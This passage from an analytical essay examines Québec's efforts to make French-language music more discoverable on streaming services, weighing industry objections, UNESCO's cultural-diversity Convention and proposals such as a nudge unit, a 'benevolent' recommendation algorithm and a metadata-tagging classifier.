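### The industry's objections

Both DIMA and Music Canada, which represents the Canadian arms of Sony, Universal and Warner, argue that regulation could harm the artists it is supposed to help. They say that people pay for streaming because they can choose what they hear, and that if services push unwanted songs at them, some will cancel or return to piracy, which pays artists nothing. Music Canada's *Consultation du ministre de la Culture et des Communications du Québec* (2024) cites a survey in which over 26% of users, and 34% of those aged 16 to 24, obtained music by infringing copyright. The survey shows that people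 have an alternative, but not how many more would turn to it because of a few French songs in their recommendations, and neither association estimates that number.

DIMA also says regulation is unnecessary because Spotify listening in Québec has grown by nearly 20% a year since 2019. But total listening can grow while the French-language share stays the same or falls.

Music Canada has a good argument against quotas for music catalogues. Services already carry nearly all recorded music, about 184 million tracks in 2023, so they could raise the French-language share substantially only by removing other songs. If, say, 3% of those tracks were in French, a 30% quota would require a service to delete nine-tenths of its catalogue. The argument doesn't apply to films, because video services carry limited selections and could license more. Québec's Act allows for this difference by letting the government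 set separate standards for music and video, and regulate recommendation and display instead of the catalogue.

The expert committee had proposed including at least one item in French in each block of recommendations, but this could lose Québec artists potential fans if their songs are recommended to the wrong listeners. Music Canada points out that a radio listener who dislikes a song does its singer little harm, but when someone skips a song on a streaming service, the software becomes less likely to offer it to that person and to others with similar habits, anywhere in the world. The mechanism is credible, but Music Canada gives no measurement of it. A service could reduce the harm by ignoring skips of compulsory recommendations, or by choosing French songs that suit the listener. It would be hard for outsiders to test whether that worked, which is a reason for the disclosure that Rioux's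 team wanted.

DIMA says local rules would be technically incompatible with services' algorithms, which run globally with no separate version for each province. Yet its submission lists many local interventions, including Apple's "Made in Québec" playlist and seven Spotify playlists devoted to French-speaking Québec artists. DIMA also says that when playlists and editorial promotion make songs more visible, algorithms quickly amplify listeners' response. A regulator could start with playlists and editorial promotion without changing the global algorithms, although it could not be sure of the effect on personal recommendations.

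The submission also seems inconsistent about listeners' choice. DIMA says that discovery always begins with the listener, but it estimates that algorithmic recommendation accounts for about 60% of listening on some services, about twice the share that Spotify's co-founder has given. The two figures may cover different services or be based on different definitions of recommendation, and outsiders lack the data to find out.

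DIMA also worries about giving data to officials, because leaks could expose trade secrets and local competitors might benefit. The Act partly addresses this concern by limiting requests to non-personal information that the minister needs and by keeping the documents confidential. These protections also mean that artists and researchers learn less.

DIMA fears that individuals or groups will use the new Charter right to sue services whenever they consider French-language content too hard to find. In *Bill 109 passes*, the law firm Blakes also says the right could allow various remedies. However, the right is limited to what the law provides, so what a claimant could demand will remain unclear until the government sets detailed standards.

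DIMA also objects that broadcasting is traditionally a federal matter and that a service might be unable to satisfy both governments. It imagines a CRTC minimum for English-language Canadian music that leaves too little room for Québec's minimum in French. Two minimums of 30% would still leave 40% of recommendations free, so they would have to be much higher to conflict directly. Substitute agreements could deal with some lesser conflicts, but they could not settle whether Québec has the constitutional power to regulate streaming services in this way. Québec asserts that power in the Act's preamble, and a court may have to decide the question.

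## International rules and responsible AI for culture

Québec claims the power to set cultural policy for companies that run their services from abroad. The 2005 Convention affirms this power for states, but the word "digital" does not appear in it. The French government therefore commissioned Rioux's team to find out whether the treaty still worked online and what UNESCO should add to it.

### The guideline that Rioux's team proposed

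Rioux later recalled that the Convention did not fit the digital age, a harsher judgment than the team made at the time. In *For a diversified Networked Culture* (2015), Rioux, Deblock and colleagues described the Convention as technologically neutral, meaning it protects cultural expressions whatever technology carries them, and judged it still useful. They criticized national cultural policies, which mostly apply to one territory and one sector at a time. They also found gaps in UNESCO's operational guidelines, which advise states on applying the Convention's articles. The guidelines on civil society and on the fund for developing countries did not mention digital technology.

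The team described five changes, each with benefits and risks.

| Change | Possible benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dematerialization: people pay for access, not ownership | Cheaper and wider access | Less money for new works |
| Disintermediation: traditional intermediaries weaken | Artists deal directly with their public | Platforms and search engines become the new intermediaries |
| Decompartmentalization: the borders between industries disappear | New art forms and business models | Different rules for competing services |
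| Delinearization: broadcasters no longer set the programme | Rare works stay available for longer | Concentration and standardization |
| Deterritorialization: works cross borders freely | More exchange and choice | National rules lose their effect |

Deterritorialization does the most damage to broadcast quotas, which depend on licences that a foreign streaming service does not need.

Part of the evidence of an imbalance between foreign and local works came from an online questionnaire, in which 73% of participants said the supply of foreign works had grown more than the supply of local ones, although 54% thought digital technology had a positive effect on cultural diversity. The team gathered its 147 usable responses through invitations and social media, so the figures reflect the beliefs of interested people, not what services offered.

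The team's main proposal was a single guideline that would apply to all the Convention's articles. It would have invited states to adapt their cultural policies, develop indicators of diversity online and share what worked. It also suggested national platforms to collect and distribute local content. States would promote the Convention's aims in international bodies that deal with trade, copyright and the internet, and study how trade agreements limit their freedom to act.

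All of this was voluntary. In *Pour une culture en réseaux diversifiée* (2015), the full French version, Rioux, Deblock and colleagues called the guideline an incentive and acknowledged that states could act without it. They argued that it would cost little and would update existing commitments. They said less about recommendation systems. They wanted governments to ensure that large platforms left room for local works, but on the algorithms themselves they advised helping cultural workers in developing countries master them. Magis criticizes this kind of remedy, and the laboratory's 2024 brief went further by demanding disclosure from the services.

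### What UNESCO's parties decided

Several governments doubted that UNESCO needed a digital guideline. In *La Convention sur la protection et la promotion de la diversité* (2016), Rioux and Tchéhouali describe three objections. Some delegations said that digital technology changes too fast for a guideline. Others thought that UNESCO had less authority in this field than the UN agencies for telecommunications and intellectual property. Developing countries feared that the project would address only rich countries' concerns.

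General wording can deal with the speed of change. The developing countries' objection is harder to answer, since a government that lacks a cultural policy or reliable internet access has more urgent problems than where its songs appear on Spotify. Even so, in June 2015 the parties unanimously adopted a proposal by France and Québec to have digital guidelines drafted. Brazil also raised the regulation of algorithms. Rioux and Tchéhouali say the team's report was among those that helped win support. This is plausible because delegations at UNESCO received the report, but both of them had worked on it.

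The parties later adopted guidelines for the digital environment, and the debate turned to a protocol, an additional treaty attached to the Convention. According to IFCCD (2025), an international federation of coalitions for cultural diversity, the parties supported creating an expert group to examine linguistic diversity, discoverability, platform transparency and the impact of AI. IFCCD reports that the group's 18 experts recommended a protocol in December 2024, partly because of the growing challenges from AI systems.

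At their conference in June 2025, the parties only ordered an analysis of whether a protocol was desirable, its technical and legal aspects, and other legal options, according to CDCE, Canada's Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions. The Coalition française's *UNESCO COP 2025 review* describes a firmer decision, in which ministers expressed a common will to develop a protocol. Both are advocacy groups, but CDCE gives more detail, and the analysis it describes leaves the parties free to decide against a protocol.

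They also decided to update the digital guidelines to reflect the effects of generative AI and large AI models. Generative AI affects discoverability because it can produce music in huge quantities. In *Vers un algorithme bienveillant*, a February 2024 bulletin, LATICCE's scientific director Guy-Philippe Wells reproduces a European Parliament resolution that makes this connection. Members argued that AI-generated tracks add to the mass of music on streaming services, which makes it more important that people can find European works. They also wanted a visible label on works generated entirely by AI.

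None of UNESCO's texts imposes duties directly on Spotify or Netflix. The Convention binds the states that have joined it, but on cultural policy it mainly confirms what they may do. The guidelines only advise them. A protocol could create stronger duties, but only for states that ratified it, and those states would still need domestic laws to regulate companies. The United States, where Netflix and Apple have their headquarters, has not joined the Convention.

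Trade agreements also limit the Convention's force. Rioux and colleagues explain that Canada and France wanted a treaty as strong as World Trade Organization agreements, but countries that favoured free trade in culture refused. Under the compromise, the Convention is not subordinate to other treaties, but it does not change states' rights and obligations under them. A government that has promised another country open digital trade therefore can't use the Convention to escape that promise.

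### A nudge unit, a hybrid forum and a research centre

In the laboratory's 2024 brief to Québec's government, Rioux and colleagues cite the 2015 guideline as a possible basis for the province's own policy and ask for a law providing for three bodies.

A hybrid forum would bring specialists and lay people together to follow developments and define the problems. The idea comes from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats both people and technical objects as participants in social change. The forum's members would include government agencies, researchers, technical experts, companies and civil society, and they could also discuss AI. The brief describes an authority built on this model as neutral and independent, but doesn't explain how it would stay independent of the streaming companies and government agencies among its members.

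A research centre would check the forum's account of the problems. It could also serve as the organisation the brief calls for to measure discoverability and look for ways to improve it. The authors say they need help because research on discoverability still comes more from the social sciences than from technical fields, and hiring computer scientists and AI specialists costs far more than a laboratory like theirs can afford.

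The nudge unit would belong to the culture ministry. A nudge, as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word, is a change in how people see their options that alters behaviour predictably without removing any option or significantly changing economic incentives. The unit might propose that services include a substantial proportion of local works in each user's recommendations by default, or send reminders to explore local artists. It could also offer labels and tax advantages to services that cooperate. (A tax advantage large enough to influence Apple would be an economic incentive, and so not a nudge by this definition.)

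Rioux and colleagues argue for nudges on the grounds that the platforms' opacity and market power make it difficult for Québec to constrain transnational companies. This argument is odd because the companies control the screens on which people choose music. If Québec cannot compel Spotify to change its recommendations, it has to persuade Spotify, which may be just as hard when the change would cost the company money or annoy its customers.

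The reasoning also conflicts with the rest of the brief, which calls for verifiable reports, usage data and a different way of dividing royalties. Most of those demands are futile if Québec can't enforce rules against these companies. The conflict would be smaller if the law covered information and left design to the unit, because a government can check whether a company has filed a report more easily than it can specify a good recommendation for millions of people. The unit could use the data to suggest changes, which services could test on some subscribers. The brief comes close to this division of work when it asks the unit to encourage platforms to turn regulators' recommendations into concrete measures.

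### Whether a default share respects listeners' autonomy

The case for a default share of local works begins with the fact that every service already has defaults, so a subscriber who never changes a setting is following the company's choices. A different default would not remove any songs, and under the brief's proposal subscribers could still adjust their recommendations.

However, defaults affect behaviour largely because many people never change them, so the freedom to opt out may mean little in practice. The purpose of a nudge also matters. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges that leave people better off by their own standards, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan, whereas the brief wants to steer people towards choices that benefit the national culture. A subscriber might enjoy the songs she is steered towards, but she might have preferred what she was hearing before.

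The default may still be justified. Governments often ask people to make small sacrifices for something they value together, and a local music scene may be such a thing. But this justification is political, so presenting the default simply as help for each listener would be misleading. The default would be easier to defend if an elected government set the share, and the service told subscribers about it and let them turn it off with one click.

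The benefit may be small. In his bulletin, Wells cites a 2019 study by Jean-Samuel Beuscart and colleagues in which algorithmic suggestions played a part in only 8% of the listening they classified, while users selected the works themselves in 59%. If 30% of recommendations were local and people played them as readily as the others, local recommendations would account for 2.4% of all listening at Beuscart's rate, or 18% at the 60% that DIMA estimates for some services. A government without the services' data would not know which effect to expect.

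### What a benevolent algorithm would be

Rioux and colleagues also wrote in July 2024 that LATICCE was developing a chatbot to recommend French-language music. It would search the streaming services' music databases and give users personal suggestions, including songs by little-known artists. They said it would use a "benevolent" algorithm and follow the principles of responsible AI. They presented it as work in progress and reported no trials with listeners.

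A chatbot avoids much of the problem of autonomy because people choose to use it. For the same reason, it would mostly reach those who already want French-language music. It would also need access to the services' databases, and that access can end suddenly, as Jamet's team found with Spotify.

Wells tried to define "benevolent" in the same February bulletin, written for a related project. Québec's culture ministry had commissioned CEIMIA, the Montréal centre of expertise in AI, to develop a benevolent recommendation system and a tool that adds metadata to music. LATICCE worked with CEIMIA on the bulletins. Wells accepts that software has no feelings and uses the word as shorthand for an algorithm whose design, interaction with users and effects on them are guided by good principles.

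His first principle is transparency. It requires designers to state their aims, such as promoting Québec works or paying local artists properly, and to explain in accessible language how the system selects songs, including the kind of filtering it uses. They must also give users a way to respond, since they have few other means of learning how recommendations affect people.

For the remaining principles, Wells draws on the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which cover human well-being, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Under these, people affected by an AI system should be able to understand and challenge its results. A singer could then ask why a service had stopped recommending her songs. Wells thinks the global music platforms fall well short of these standards. He also mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which express a fear of losing control over machines, but finds them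 of little use for culture. The AI problems that he and the 2024 brief discuss concern market power, opacity and the place of local works.

On fairness, he cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of facial analysis software, which misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The comparison shows that a technical process can look neutral and still serve some groups badly, but not that music services do this to Québec artists. Jamet's experiment tests that much more directly.

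These principles don't specify who decides what counts as benevolent. Wells wanted recommendations to reflect shared values rather than mainly the platforms' economic interests, but in early 2024 his project team was still choosing its principles. Some of his example aims can conflict. Giving priority to Québec songs leaves less room for music from elsewhere, and collecting data to learn users' tastes reduces their privacy. Transparency would let users see which aim had priority, but the designers would still need a way to choose between them. The hybrid forum could be a good place to make that choice, since listeners and artists would have a say. Otherwise the decision would fall to researchers, a ministry and any streaming service that agreed to work with them.

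### The metadata tool

For Wells, a song that recommendation software does not link to any other is like an island that only people with a map can find. In his April 2024 bulletin, *Métadonnées*, he describes how CEIMIA's tool might create more links. A classifier would analyse an audio file for features such as mood, lyrical themes, chord progression and the singer's timbre, and add them to the song's metadata. A service could use this metadata to suggest an unknown singer to fans of a famous one, even if few people had played her songs.

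At that point the classifier was still an idea, and the project lacked recordings to train it on. No public database held enough local music. Works in the public domain might be too old to train the software for contemporary songs, while newer recordings would require agreements with artists and producers. Wells wanted those agreements to limit use of the recordings to purposes set out in advance, because rights holders worry about what AI companies do with their music.

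Collège La Cité in Ottawa had already tested a simpler tool. In April 2024 it announced that its pilot software identified French-language tracks with 86% success and detected French lyrics with 93% accuracy. These are good results for a pilot, but errors matter more when French songs are rare. If 100 of 1,000 tracks had French lyrics and the software were right 93% of the time on both kinds, it would find 93 of the French songs and wrongly flag 63 others. About 40% of the songs it labelled French would not be French. To enforce a quota, a regulator would need a more accurate tool or people to check the labels.

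Better metadata might also make little difference to recommendations. Wells asks whether the services' algorithms use an audio file's metadata, since outsiders do not know. Bisaillon, a co-author of the 2024 brief, was working with partners in Québec and France to find out. They planned to enrich the metadata of lesser-known artists and see whether the services then linked them to popular artists with similar traits. If the services ignore the extra information, a good classifier will not improve their recommendations, though LATICCE's chatbot might still be able to use it.
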